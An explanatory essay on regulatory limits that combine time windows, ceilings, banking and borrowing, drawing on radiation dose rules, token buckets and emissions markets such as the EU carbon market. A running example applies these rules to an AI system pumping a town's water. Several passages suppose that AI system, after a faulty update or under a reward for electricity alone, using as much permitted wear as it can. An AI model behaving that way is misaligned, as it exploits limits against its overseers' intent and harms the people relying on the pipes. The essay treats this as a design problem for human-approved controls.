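Radiation rules combine a long-term limit with a short-term one. The ICRP's limits for workers, for example, are 100 mSv over five years and 50 mSv in any one year. The ICRP averaged over five years to give employers flexibility, according to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*. A worker can receive 50 mSv in a year of heavy repairs if their five-year total stays within 100 mSv.

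The protection depends on how the regulator sets the five-year periods. The ICRP refers to "defined periods", which can be fixed blocks, such as years 1 to 5 and years 6 to 10. Suppose a worker receives 50 mSv in each of years 4, 5, 6 and 7 and nothing in the other years. Each block contains 100 mSv, so the employer has complied, although the worker has received 200 mSv in four years.

The UK's *Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* close this gap. They limit the dose to 100 mSv "in any period of five consecutive calendar years", with the same ceiling of 50 in any single year. This is a rolling window, because a new five-year span starts every January:

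| Year | Dose in the example | Most that fixed blocks allow | Most that a rolling span allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 mSv | 50 mSv | 50 mSv |
| 5 | 50 mSv | 50 mSv | 50 mSv |
| 6 | 50 mSv | 50 mSv | 0 |
| 7 | 50 mSv | 50 mSv | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 50 mSv |

Under the UK's wording, a worker who had received 50 mSv in each of years 4 and 5 could receive no further dose until year 9, when year 4 drops out of the five-year span.

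In the UK, the ordinary limit is 20 mSv in a calendar year, and an employer can use the five-year limit only after showing that the ordinary one is impracticable for the work. The employer must consult the affected workers, tell them in writing, and normally notify the authorities 28 days in advance. If a worker's dose may have passed 20 mSv in a year, the employer must investigate whether the worker is at risk of exceeding the five-year limit.

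Even the UK's span moves only once a year, so a worker could receive 50 mSv in December and another 50 in January. A window that moved every day would prevent this, but the employer would need to know each day's dose, and many badges are read only once a month or less often.

Over a forty-year career, fixed blocks and rolling spans allow the same total dose, so under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, choosing between them hardly changes a worker's lifetime risk. The choice matters more for harms that depend on the dose received in a short time. It also matters more for supervision, because a rolling span gives an employer less time to build up a large dose before somebody has to intervene.

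Fixed blocks also give people a reason to plan around the reset. If the town allowed 120 units of wear per calendar year, the AI system could use 120 units in the last four months of one year and another 120 in the first four months of the next. A rolling window removes any advantage in waiting for a reset date. It needs a longer record, but a computer can easily store 365 daily entries.

### A list of windows and ceilings

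The radiation rule is a list of two pairs, each consisting of a window length and a ceiling: (1 year, 50 mSv) and (5 years, 100 mSv). In general, a regulator can write

(w₁, W₁), (w₂, W₂), …, (wₙ, Wₙ)

and require that the sum of the flows in every window of length wₖ stay at or below Wₖ, for every pair on the list. A rate limit is the list with the single pair (1, r), and a cumulative cap is the list with the single pair (T, B).

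Adding another time window with its own ceiling doesn't always change what is allowed. A longer window matters only if its ceiling is lower than the total that the shorter windows allow. For example, a limit of 100 mSv over five years matters alongside a limit of 50 mSv in any one year, because the annual limit alone would allow 250 mSv over five years. A shorter window matters only if its ceiling is lower than those of the longer windows, so a limit of 120 mSv in any one year would add nothing to a limit of 100 mSv over five years.

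On any day, the amount that may still be added is the smallest remainder on the list:

allowance today = the smallest, over all k, of Wₖ − (sum of the flows in the previous wₖ − 1 days)

For the pipes, the engineers might choose these pairs:

(1 day, 1 unit), (30 days, 20 units), (365 days, 120 units), (3,650 days, 900 units)

The monthly and yearly ceilings limit how much the AI system can use before the next monthly review and the next inspection. If it has used 19.4 units in the past 29 days, 95 in the past 364 and 410 in total, it has 1 unit left under the daily ceiling, 0.6 under the monthly, 25 under the yearly and 490 under the total. The gate approves schedules of up to 0.6 units that day, the smallest of the four remainders.

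The list protects the pipes, but it can leave the town short of water. An AI system that always pumped as much as the limits allowed would cause 1 unit of wear a day for twenty days, stop for ten, and repeat until day 170, when it would have used its 120 units for the year. The gate would then block every schedule until day 366. If even the gentlest schedule that keeps the taps running causes 0.1 units of wear a day, the town would have to override the gate or go without water for half a year.

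### The token bucket

Network engineers face a similar problem when they limit how much data a computer may send. A strict limit at every moment would slow down short bursts that the network could carry, while a daily total would let one computer flood the network for an hour. A common solution is the *token bucket*. The computer uses one token for each unit of data it sends. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, and unused tokens collect in a reserve that holds at most b, with any excess discarded.

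In a window of w periods, the computer can spend the tokens that arrive and whatever was in the reserve at the start, so

sum of flows in any w periods ≤ r × w + b

One rule with two numbers, r and b, therefore sets a ceiling for windows of every length. The rule is a rate limit if b is zero, because nothing carries over, and a cumulative cap of b if r is zero, because the reserve never refills.

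A bucket for the pipes could add 0.24 units a day and hold a reserve of 12. It would allow at most 19.2 units in thirty days, 99.6 in a year and 888 in ten years, all within the limits the engineers listed. The AI system would have at least 0.24 units available every morning, whatever it did the day before, so it could always run the gentlest schedule. In a heatwave it could pump at 1 unit a day for about two weeks before the reserve ran out.

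The bucket works for the reservoir too, because the shortfall fades. If a share γ of a stock disappears in each period, a bucket keeps the stock at or below

r / γ + b

provided the stock starts at zero. The first term is the level that a constant flow of r approaches, and the second is the largest burst that can come on top. Earlier, the engineers kept the dry-season shortfall below 100 megalitres with a plain limit of 5 a day. A bucket of 4 megalitres a day with a reserve of 20 gives the same guarantee, since 4 / 0.05 + 20 = 100. The AI system can now draw an extra 24 megalitres on the day of a large fire, which the plain limit would forbid. In exchange, the highest flow it can keep up for ever falls by a fifth.

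### The full list for the pumps

The engineers keep the daily gate because the bucket alone would allow 12.24 units of wear in one day. They also cap pressure at 10 bar, the most the invented network can withstand (1 bar is roughly atmospheric pressure).

| What the limit applies to | Window | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Water pressure | Any moment | 10 bar |
| Pipe wear | Any day | 1 unit |
| Pipe wear | Any w days | 0.24 × w + 12 units |
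| Pipe wear | The whole ten years | 900 units |
| Reservoir shortfall | Any w days | 4 × w + 20 megalitres |

The cap of 900 is useful even though the bucket allows only 888 units in ten years. The bucket's total keeps growing if the rule runs longer, and would reach 1,326 units after fifteen years. Some charges also bypass the bucket. Reversing the flow in the old iron main would add 182.6 units, far more than the bucket's reserve of 12, so if the engineers approved it, the charge would go straight to the ledger. With the bucket still running at 0.24 a day, total wear could reach about 1,070 units in ten years. The cap would force the engineers to lower the daily rate when they approved the reversal.

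The bucket also discards much of what a careful system leaves unused. If the AI system starts a year with an empty reserve and runs the gentlest schedule throughout, it uses 36.5 of the 87.6 units that arrive, keeps 12 in reserve, and loses the other 39.

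## Banking: carrying unused allowance forward

Instead of discarding the allowance that the bucket can't hold, the town could keep it on the ledger for later years. This is *banking*, and the balance follows a simple rule:

bank(t) = bank(t − 1) + a(t) − e(t), and never below zero

Here a(t) is the new allowance for period t. If the regulator puts no limit on the bank, total flows up to any date can't exceed the total allowances issued by then. A series of yearly limits then works like a cumulative cap that grows each year. Banking doesn't raise the total allowed over the life of the rule, but some of the harm may come later than the yearly limits alone would permit.

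### What a bank gains and what it risks

Suppose a power company would emit 100 tonnes a year without a rule, and a regulator gives it 90 allowances this year and 70 next year. Without banking, it has to cut 10 tonnes and then 30. If the first tonne cut in a year costs €1, the second €2 and so on, the company pays €55 this year and €465 next year, or €520 in all. With banking, it can carry 10 allowances forward and cut 20 tonnes each year for €420. It saves €100, and 10 tonnes of the reduction come a year early. Banked allowances also help a company through a cold winter, when it burns more fuel than it planned.

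The risk is that companies use a large bank all at once, or use it to avoid a later limit. If an industry receives 100 allowances a year and uses 80 for ten years, it has 200 in the bank. It could then emit 300 tonnes in year eleven. If the regulator lowers the annual limit to 50 that year, the industry could instead keep emitting 80 tonnes a year for more than six years.

Whether that delay is a problem depends partly on how the companies got the 200. If they cleaned up early, the public has already benefited. If the limit of 100 was higher than anybody needed, the surplus took no effort to build up, and it weakens the later limit without having brought any earlier benefit.

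### A dose allowance that grew with age

From about 1960 until the early 1990s, US rules let radiation workers carry unused dose forward. The most a worker of age N could have accumulated was

5 × (N − 18) rem

At age 30, the formula allowed a cumulative dose of 60 rem (600 mSv). An employer with a record of the worker's earlier doses could allow up to 3 rem in any quarter, or 12 rem (120 mSv) in a year, as long as the worker's total stayed within the formula. Otherwise, the limit was 1.25 rem a quarter, or 5 rem a year.

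The allowance built up from the worker's eighteenth birthday, whether or not the worker had been exposed to radiation. A worker who took a first nuclear job at 30 therefore started with 60 rem of unused allowance. At the peak dose of 12 rem a year, with 5 rem of new allowance each year, the balance fell by 7 rem a year. The employer could give this worker the peak dose for eight years in a row, 96 rem in all, without breaking the rule.

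The formula did limit the lifetime total, allowing 235 rem by age 65, the same as 5 rem a year for 47 years. Under the linear no-threshold model, the timing of the dose hardly matters, though a dose later in life usually does somewhat less harm than the same dose at 20.

Regulators objected to the yearly peak of 12 rem, which was more than twice the average rate behind the formula, and estimates of the risk per rem were rising. Few employers needed such doses, since most monitored workers received well under 1 rem a year. The ICRP gave up the age formula in 1977, and the NRC replaced it with a flat limit of 5 rem a year in its 1991 rules. A worker who begins at 30 can now accumulate 175 rem by 65, instead of 235 under the formula.

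The five-year total in the NRC's July 2026 proposal would bring back a much smaller bank.

### Eleven million tons of sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress created a market in allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Each allowance covered one short ton (907 kilograms), and companies could sell allowances or keep them for as long as they liked. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the dirtiest power plants. The second phase, from 2000, covered nearly all large fossil-fuel plants and gave them fewer allowances for the same amount of fuel.

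In the first phase the government issued about 38.1 million allowances, and the plants emitted about 26.5 million tons. Companies banked the other 11.6 million allowances, 30 per cent of the total, because they expected reductions to cost more in the second phase. They began using the bank in 2000, when plants emitted about 11.2 million tons against roughly 10 million new allowances. By 2005 about 6 million banked allowances were left. Companies spread the withdrawals over several years, which avoided the sudden release that such a large bank made possible. Lakes and soils recover slowly from acid rain, so the early cuts were worthwhile even though companies emitted some of the saved tons later.

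Economists disagree about how much money the market saved, mainly because they compare it with different alternatives. *Markets for Clean Air* (Ellerman and colleagues, 2000) estimates that it saved about $20 billion over thirteen years compared with holding each plant to its own allowances. Banking accounted for only about $1.3 billion of this, and trade between plants for the rest. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2018) finds that the market saved only about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emission standard.

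Chan and colleagues also found that plants in the western half of the country had sold allowances to plants in the more densely populated east. The resulting health damage in 2002 was about $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had emitted only what its own allowances, including banked ones, permitted. Both scenarios include banking, so the extra damage comes from moving pollution between places. A national cap, with or without banking, does not prevent local peaks. Separate air quality standards still applied to each area, and companies could not use allowances to get around them.

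The bank of sulphur dioxide allowances lost its value. In 2005 EPA adopted a rule that would have required many plants to surrender two allowances per ton from 2010, but it let each allowance from before 2010 still cover a full ton. The price of an allowance rose to more than $1,000. A court struck down the rule in 2008, and the replacement used new allowances that companies could not obtain with old ones. By 2012 an old allowance cost less than a dollar. Companies that had cut emissions early and saved their allowances got almost nothing for them, which gives others a reason to doubt that allowances they save will keep their value.

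### Nitrogen oxides at half value

Nitrogen oxides from power plants help form ground-level ozone on hot days. In 1999, several north-eastern states started a market in allowances to emit these gases, and EPA extended the approach to most of the eastern United States from 2003. Both markets covered only May to September. Regulators worried that companies would use a large bank of allowances in a single hot summer, when ozone does the most harm.

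They therefore made part of a large bank worth half, in a method called *progressive flow control*. The trigger was a bank larger than 10 per cent of the allowances for the coming season. If B is the number of allowances for the season and K is the number in the bank, the share of each company's bank that kept its full value was

0.1 × B / K

To cover a ton of emissions with the rest, a company had to surrender two allowances.

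If the season's limit is 500,000 tons and companies hold 200,000 allowances from earlier years, the total held is above the 50,000 trigger and the rule applies. The share of banked allowances that keep their full value is 50,000 / 200,000 = 25 per cent. A company with 1,000 banked allowances can therefore use 250 of them at one per ton. The other 750 cover only 375 tons, so its bank covers 625 tons in total.

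For the whole region, the bank covers 50,000 + 150,000 / 2 = 125,000 tons instead of 200,000. Emissions that summer can reach 625,000 tons, compared with 700,000 without the rule. The discount makes a large release use more allowances but does not cap it. If the bank grows to 400,000 tons, it covers 50,000 + 350,000 / 2 = 225,000 tons, and emissions can reach 725,000.

The discount also depends on how many allowances other companies save. A company that saves 1,000 allowances doesn't know how many will count in full until the regulator has added up all the accounts. It may leave its half-value allowances in the bank and hope for a better ratio the next year, but if many companies do this, the bank stays large and the ratio does not improve.

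In 2023 EPA instead adopted a rule for nitrogen oxides that put a ceiling on the bank. Each year it would have shrunk every account in proportion to bring the bank down to no more than 21 per cent of the states' total limits, or 10.5 per cent from 2030. If those limits totalled 500,000 tons, the 21 per cent ceiling would have kept the bank to 105,000 tons at the start of a season and that season's emissions to 605,000. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in June 2024, for reasons unrelated to the bank.

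### The European carbon surplus

The European Union's carbon market covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe. Each allowance permits one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas. Governments auction more than half of the allowances and give the rest to industry for free.

The EU set the number of allowances years in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, factories produced and emitted less, and companies bought cheap international credits to use in place of allowances. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies held 1,750 million spare allowances in 2012, more than twice the 833 million at which the EU now starts to reduce the surplus. By 2013 the allowance price had fallen below €5 a tonne, which gave companies little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

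The EU first held back 900 million allowances from auctions between 2014 and 2016. Since 2019 it has run a *market stability reserve*, which Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, compares to an overflow container. When companies hold more than 833 million spare allowances, the EU auctions fewer and puts the difference in the reserve. When they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million a year from the reserve. Unlike the American discount on nitrogen oxides, the reserve reduces future auctions and doesn't change the allowances companies have already saved.

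Since 2023 the EU has also *invalidated*, or permanently cancelled, the allowances in the reserve above a certain number, which has been 400 million since 2024. The Commission's figures up to the end of 2024 fit together, in millions:

900 held back + 2,700 taken in since 2019 − 3,200 invalidated = 400

The 3.2 billion cancelled allowances equal almost three years of emissions at the 2025 level, which the climate think tank Sandbag estimates at 1,139 million tonnes. Sandbag reports that the EU cancelled another 270 million on 1 January 2026, leaving 1,902 million unused. Companies held 874 million of these, and the EU kept the rest in various reserves. The total is enough for about twenty months of emissions, though nobody can use those in the reserves until the EU releases them.

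#### The April 2026 proposal to end invalidation

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances. It argued that the old surplus was gone and that the EU would need a larger reserve from the mid-2030s, when new allowances become scarce. In its view, continued invalidation would reduce supply over the coming decades and raise prices now and later.

Neither Parliament nor the national governments fully agreed. Parliament voted to keep invalidation but raise the threshold to 650 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). The governments wanted to suspend invalidation until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). On 20 October the two sides agreed to continue invalidation above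 a threshold of 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Adnkronos, *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*). At the end of November the governments still had to adopt it formally.

The new threshold of 700 million allowances may matter less than the pause in cancellation it creates. The EU will put 190 million allowances into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). At that rate, about 16 million a month, a reserve of 400 million would take nineteen months to reach the threshold. If the surplus shrinks in the meantime, the EU will stop adding to the reserve before it reaches 700 million. A Polish diplomat quoted in UA.News' *EU to raise ETS allowance withdrawal threshold to 700 million*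 called the 700 million figure mainly theoretical and said the real gain was that cancellation would stop.

#### The July 2026 proposal to halve the intake rate

When the surplus is large, the EU now puts 24 per cent of it into the reserve each year. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes a wider reform proposal, published on 17 July, that would cut this rate to 12 per cent from 2028. Existing law would make the same cut in 2031.

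The effect depends on the size of the surplus, because a different rule applies just above 833 million. There, the EU takes in only the excess over 833 million, so that it doesn't push the surplus below that level. At present this rule applies up to 1,096 million, the point at which 24 per cent of the surplus equals the excess. At 12 per cent the two are equal at 947 million, which is the new threshold in the proposal. In millions of allowances:

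| Surplus held by companies | Yearly intake at 24% | Yearly intake at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 67 | 67 |
| 1,023 | 190 | 123 |
| 1,500 | 360 | 180 |

The row for 1,023 million corresponds to the current intake of 190 million. With a surplus of that size, halving the rate would reduce the intake by about a third. From 2028 the EU would also subtract about 173 million from the surplus to account for past demand from airlines. This less noticeable part of the reform would have a bigger effect, because the same 1,023 million would then count as 850 million and the intake would be only 17 million.

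The July proposal is at an earlier stage than the April one. Tin Tức's *EU tiến gần thỏa thuận cải tổ thị trường carbon* reports that environment ministers will discuss the reform from 11 December and that Parliament expects to vote on it mid-month. Governments and Parliament must then negotiate a common text, which they hope to finish early in 2027.

Sandbag estimates that the July reform as a whole, which also slows the yearly decline in new allowances, would add 1,903 million allowances by 2040. The unused allowances in 2040 would cover 5.6 years of emissions if emissions fall as fast as the EU intends, but 1.7 years if they fall more slowly, in line with an EU-wide cut of 75 per cent instead of 85. The bank would therefore be largest, and the pressure for further cuts weakest, if companies cut emissions as fast as the EU wants.

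### A total that depends on behaviour

Unless allowances are invalidated, their number fixes total emissions in the long run. If a government closes a coal power station that would have emitted another 10 million tonnes, the station's owner no longer needs 10 million allowances. Others can use them immediately or years later, so the closure changes who emits and when, but not the total. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

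Invalidation changes this. The 10 million spare allowances add to the surplus, and the EU responds by auctioning fewer. If the surplus is large enough for the 24 per cent rate to apply throughout, 2.4 million go into the reserve in the first year and about 7.5 million within five years. If the reserve is already full, the EU cancels the same number. Total emissions then fall by about 7.5 million tonnes, because other companies can use only the remaining 2.5 million or so allowances. At a rate of 12 per cent, only about 4.7 million would enter the reserve within five years. *New EU ETS Phase 4 Rules Temporarily Puncture Waterbed* (Perino, 2018) describes this effect, which ends once the surplus falls below 833 million.

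The same mechanism applies in a recession, in a warm winter, or when power companies decide to hold more allowances as insurance. The total that Europe may emit therefore depends on how many allowances companies bank and how long they keep them.

Supporters see cancelling surplus allowances as an improvement on a fixed total. A country that pays to close its coal plants then reduces emissions overall, instead of making allowances cheaper for its neighbours. A surplus is also evidence that cutting emissions was easier than the EU expected, or that output was lower, so cancelling part of it corrects a limit that was too generous. Because warming depends on total emissions over time, cancelling an allowance that somebody would have used prevents lasting harm.

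Critics answer that a company planning a steel plant needs to know how many allowances will exist in 2040, and that this is harder to predict when the total changes with other companies' decisions. Cancellation also removes allowances that could calm the market in a later shortage, as the Commission argued in April. Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS* reports that the Czech party ODS abstained because it preferred the Commission's plan to end cancellation. Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirates voted for the compromise, although she would have liked a stricter rule.

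Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl raise a subtler objection in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (2021). Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper by then, so they save fewer and emit more now. The surplus shrinks, the EU cancels fewer allowances, and total emissions can be higher than if the government had announced nothing. A policy that reduces emissions straight away increases the surplus, so the EU cancels more allowances and total emissions fall.

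These objections concern predictability and incentives. Invalidation can only reduce how many of the issued allowances Europe can use, so it does not weaken protection from harm, though it does hurt companies that have to plan investments. Ending invalidation would bring back the waterbed effect, since every allowance in the reserve could eventually return to the market. The compromise has the same effect while the reserve holds fewer than 700 million allowances.

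### A capped bank for the pumps

The town's engineers can choose among the same rules. Their bucket adds 87.6 units of allowed wear a year and holds at most 12 in reserve, while the gentlest schedule uses 36.5 a year. Suppose the AI system runs that schedule for five years and then, after a faulty update, starts using as much allowance as it can:

| Rule for unused allowance | Saved after five gentle years | Most wear possible in year six |
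|---|---|---|
| Discard everything beyond the reserve of 12 | 12 units | 100 units |
| Bank up to 20 more | 32 units | 120 units |
| Bank 20 more at full value and the rest at half | 144 units | 231 units |
| Bank everything | 256 units | 343 units |

With unlimited banking, the faulty system could run at the gate's ceiling of 1 unit a day for about eleven months. The ten-year cap of 900 units would not stop it, because total wear after six years would be only 526 units. If an inspection then lowered the cap to 720 units, as in the earlier example, the engineers would have 194 units left for four years, or 0.13 a day. If banking had been limited to 20 units, they would have 418 units left, or 0.29 a day.

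The engineers choose the bank of 20, which gives the AI system some extra room in a difficult year and keeps the yearly maximum at the 120 units they first had in mind. Even under the half-value rule, the amount available would keep growing for as long as the system saved, as with the nitrogen oxides.

They keep the 20 units in a separate account, and an engineer has to approve each withdrawal. Without that approval, the faulty system can use only the ordinary reserve, and the engineers would probably notice a problem in the daily wear figures before that reserve ran out.

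The engineers cancel any unused allowance beyond 20 units, so the pipes last longer. After ten years of light use, the pipes would have 365 units of wear and could bear another 635, enough for seventeen more years at the same rate. Unlike a power company, which might object that it had earned the cancelled allowances, the AI system has no claim to them. The engineers do have to consider its objective, though. If they reward it only for saving electricity, it has no reason to limit wear on the pipes once the account is full, and it may use the whole 0.24 units every day. They can avoid this by also penalizing wear when they judge its schedules.

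The reservoir's engineers let the AI system carry forward no more than the 20 megalitres its bucket holds. If the system draws little water in March, the reservoir fills up and the surplus runs over the spillway. That water is gone by August, so a larger bank would let the system take water the town doesn't have.

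## Borrowing: using future allowance early

If the pump system's balance can never fall below zero, the AI system can only use what it has already saved or received. The engineers could also let it pump harder in a hot week and make up for this later by using less than its daily allowance. This is *borrowing*. The balance, bank(t), follows the same equation as for banking, but it has to be at or above zero only on the last day of the rule, T:

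bank(T) ≥ 0

If the borrower repays in full, the total by the last day is no higher than the rule allows. But the harm comes earlier, and until the last day nobody knows whether the borrower will repay.

### Why companies borrow too much

Suppose a company would emit 100 tonnes a year without a rule. It holds allowances for 80 tonnes this year and 80 tonnes in a year two decades from now. In each year, the first tonne it cuts costs €1, the second €2, and so on. If it cuts 20 tonnes in both years, the last tonne costs €20 each time. At 5 per cent interest, the company needs only about €7.50 today to pay a €20 bill in twenty years, so it saves money by postponing some of the cuts. If it can borrow allowances from the later year one for one, it will cut about 11 tonnes now and 29 later.

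Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that in many cases firms that can move emissions freely across time pollute too much early and too little later. Their model concerns pollution that does its damage when it is emitted. If a tonne does the same damage in any year, a company that postpones its cuts by twenty years saves money, but the people living nearby suffer the damage twenty years sooner.

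Forbidding all trade across time isn't the best answer either. If a gas shortage makes every cut twice as expensive this year, a company that must cut 20 tonnes each year pays €40 for the last tonne this year and €20 for the last tonne next year. It would save money by moving some of this year's cuts to next year.

Kling and Rubin therefore propose "modified banking", which changes the exchange rate between periods. Hasegawa and Salant's *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (2015) illustrates it with a rate of 5 per cent. A firm that borrows one allowance owes 1.05 a year later, and a firm that banks one gets 1.05 back. In the gas shortage, the company would borrow about 6.6 allowances and repay 6.9, which lowers its total cost by about a ninth. The extra damage this year and the larger reduction next year have the same present value, so society loses nothing. The company with the twenty-year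 choice would owe 2.65 allowances for each one borrowed and have no reason to borrow.

Kling and Rubin warn that this simple version works only if each extra tonne does the same damage however much others emit, and if that damage stays the same over time.

### The interest on an allowance account

Carbon dioxide does its damage for as long as it stays in the air, so the interest has to reflect the stock. Leiby and Rubin extended the method to such pollutants in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2001). In their result, the interest that an allowance account should carry is

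interest(t) = d(t) / V(t) − γ

Here d(t) is the damage that one extra unit of stock does in year t, and V(t) is the discounted value of all the damage the unit does from year t onwards as it decays.

The formula follows from setting the price of an allowance equal to V, the full harm of one more unit, which leads companies to make the right choices. Companies will hold allowances only if they earn the same return as money, the discount rate ρ (rho). From one year to the next, V grows by ρ because the later damage is closer, grows by γ because a unit emitted a year later has had a year less to decay, and shrinks by d / V because one year's damage is over. The price therefore rises at the rate ρ + γ − d / V. Interest paid in allowances has to supply the rest of the return, so the interest rate is ρ − (ρ + γ − d / V) = d / V − γ.

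If a unit of stock does the same damage every year for ever, V = d / (ρ + γ), and the formula gives

interest = (ρ + γ) − γ = ρ

The interest then equals the social discount rate, however fast the pollutant decays. If a tonne does €4 of damage a year and never decays, and the discount rate is 2 per cent, its total discounted harm is €200. Emitting it a year early adds €4, which is 2 per cent of €200. At that rate, someone who borrows one allowance for ten years should repay about 1.22 allowances.

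If only the final total matters and nothing decays, d is zero until the end, γ is zero, and so is the interest, so one-for-one trading is right. Akao and Managi (2007) identify the same exception in *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy*. The exception fits the pipes, because the town cares about their total wear on the last day, not when it occurred. A carbon budget also limits only the total, but a warmer decade harms people even if a later one is no warmer than planned.

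The interest rate for carbon dioxide also depends on whether damage grows. If the damage per tonne rises by a share g each year, for example because more people and buildings are exposed to floods, the formula gives a rate of ρ − g. If ρ and g are both 2 per cent, one-for-one trading would again be right. So an economist who expects damage to grow with the economy can defend a much lower rate than one who expects it to stay flat.

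The interest can be negative for a stock that fades. If the town cared only about the reservoir's level at the end of the dry season, the AI system could draw 20 megalitres two weeks early and repay less than 10, since 5 per cent of the remaining shortfall refills each day. But the town also needs water during those two weeks in case of fire, which raises the interest rate again.

#### What the regulator would have to know

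The derivation assumes that companies and society discount the future at the same rate. Akao and Managi give a version that allows the rates to differ, in which interest on the allowance account equals the market interest rate minus the growth rate of the right allowance price. If damage per tonne is constant, the right price is constant too, so interest on the account must equal the full market rate. If the account's rate were 2 per cent and the market rate 5 per cent, companies would still gain by postponing their cuts.

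A regulator would therefore need to forecast the damage from emissions, the cost of cutting them, and interest rates for the whole life of the rule. Leiby and Rubin concede that a regulator might prefer to issue the right number of allowances each year and forbid banking and borrowing. Akao and Managi considered a bank that records each account in money, valuing allowances at their market price, so that the ordinary interest rate applies. This can produce the right result, but it can also produce others, and the regulator can't tell in advance which.

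Whether borrowing is worthwhile also depends on how steeply damage rises with emissions. Hasegawa and Salant describe a result by Yates and Cronshaw (2001) for a regulator who doesn't know companies' costs. Under certain conditions, trading allowances across time is worthwhile only if the damage from each extra tonne emitted rises less steeply than the cost of each extra tonne cut. A year of extra carbon dioxide hardly changes the damage that the next tonne does, which favours borrowing. In a river close to losing its oxygen, each extra tonne of pollution does much more damage than the one before, which weighs against borrowing.

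Borrowing also makes it harder to correct a cap. *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty* (Tarui, 2002) compares two rules for a pollutant that decays at an unknown rate. The regulator either fixes all allowances at the start and lets firms bank and borrow, or forbids both and sets the second period's limit after measuring the stock. The first rule never does better on average, and generally does worse. It can match the second only if the regulator may change the allowances later.

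The pump example shows why. After the inspection in year three lowered the cap, the AI system had 450 units left for seven years. If it had also borrowed 200, it would have had 250 left, or 0.098 a day, which is less than the 0.1 a day that even the gentlest schedule needs.

### Borrowing in emissions markets

Few programmes have openly allowed borrowing, but many permit a little through their deadlines. Hasegawa and Salant list the rules as of 2015. In the European carbon market, companies received each year's allowances before they had to account for the previous year's emissions, so they could always cover one year's emissions with the next year's allowances. In the market run by several north-eastern US states, companies settled accounts every three years and could emit in the meantime without holding any allowances.

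California also had three-year periods but required companies to surrender allowances for 30 per cent of their emissions each year. A company that emitted 100 tonnes a year and held no spare allowances would owe allowances for 240 tonnes at the final settlement instead of 300. If it went bankrupt just before then, the shortfall would be a fifth smaller.

The Waxman-Markey climate bill, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2009 but the Senate never voted on, would have let companies use the next year's allowances without interest. They could also have used allowances from two to five years ahead, at 8 per cent interest a year.

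Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the penalty for exceeding a limit worked like interest on borrowed allowance. Akao and Managi point out that a country that exceeded its limit in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent. Over five years, that is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year.

### The UK's 1 per cent

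The UK has a legal limit on greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period. Section 17 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* allows the government to borrow up to 1 per cent of the next period's budget, which then shrinks by the same amount, with no interest. The budget for 2018 to 2022 was 2,544 million tonnes, so the government could have borrowed at most 25 million tonnes from it for the previous period, about three weeks of emissions.

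The government must first consult the authorities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and get advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. It can decide as late as 31 May in the second year after the earlier period ends. By then it knows how much the country emitted, so the provision mainly serves to cover a small overshoot.

The dispute has been about banking, on which the Act sets no such ceiling. According to the Climate Change Committee's *Carry-forward of surplus emissions*, emissions from 2013 to 2017 were 384 million tonnes below the budget, and carrying any of this forward would undermine the Act's integrity. In 2019 the government carried 88 million tonnes forward anyway. The minister, Skidmore (2019), called the decision "a technical one" in *Carbon Budgets*, an answer to a parliamentary question. The government later told the committee that it would not use the 88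 million tonnes.

The next surplus was 391 million tonnes, more than fifteen times what the government could have borrowed. The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) attributed most of it to outside causes, notably the pandemic and an EU decision on its carbon market, and advised against using the surplus. The committee had also designed the budgets when the 2050 goal was an 80 per cent cut instead of net zero, and had assumed that no surplus would carry over.

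Gabbatiss (2024) explained in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'* that the surplus was worth about a year of emissions. The budget for 2023 to 2027 is 1,950 million tonnes. With the surplus added, the UK could have emitted an average of 468 million tonnes a year, compared with about 406 million in 2022.

On 24 May 2024, a week before the deadline, Coutinho (2024), then energy secretary, confirmed that the government would not carry the surplus forward. The decision applies only to that surplus. The UK government's *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover* predicted another surplus for 2023 to 2027, and ministers have until 31 May 2029 to decide what to do with it.

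The committee's case against carrying over the surplus is strongest where the surplus came from a recession. Even then, the Act can defensibly treat banking more leniently than borrowing, because the country has already avoided the banked emissions, while repaying borrowed ones depends on a later government keeping an earlier one's promise.

### A separate account for exceptional doses

US radiation rules let a worker exceed the annual dose limit of 50 mSv without lowering the worker's limit in later years. An employer may authorise a *planned special exposure* in an exceptional situation, when alternatives that would avoid the higher dose are unavailable or impracticable. The employer must approve the exposure in writing beforehand and tell the worker its purpose, the expected dose and the risks.

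Planned special exposures have their own limits of 50 mSv in any year and 250 mSv in a lifetime. A worker can therefore receive 100 mSv in one year, half under the ordinary limit and half under the special one. The special dose doesn't reduce the next year's ordinary limit. Accidental doses above the ordinary limits do count toward the special limits, so a worker who has had one has less room for a planned special exposure.

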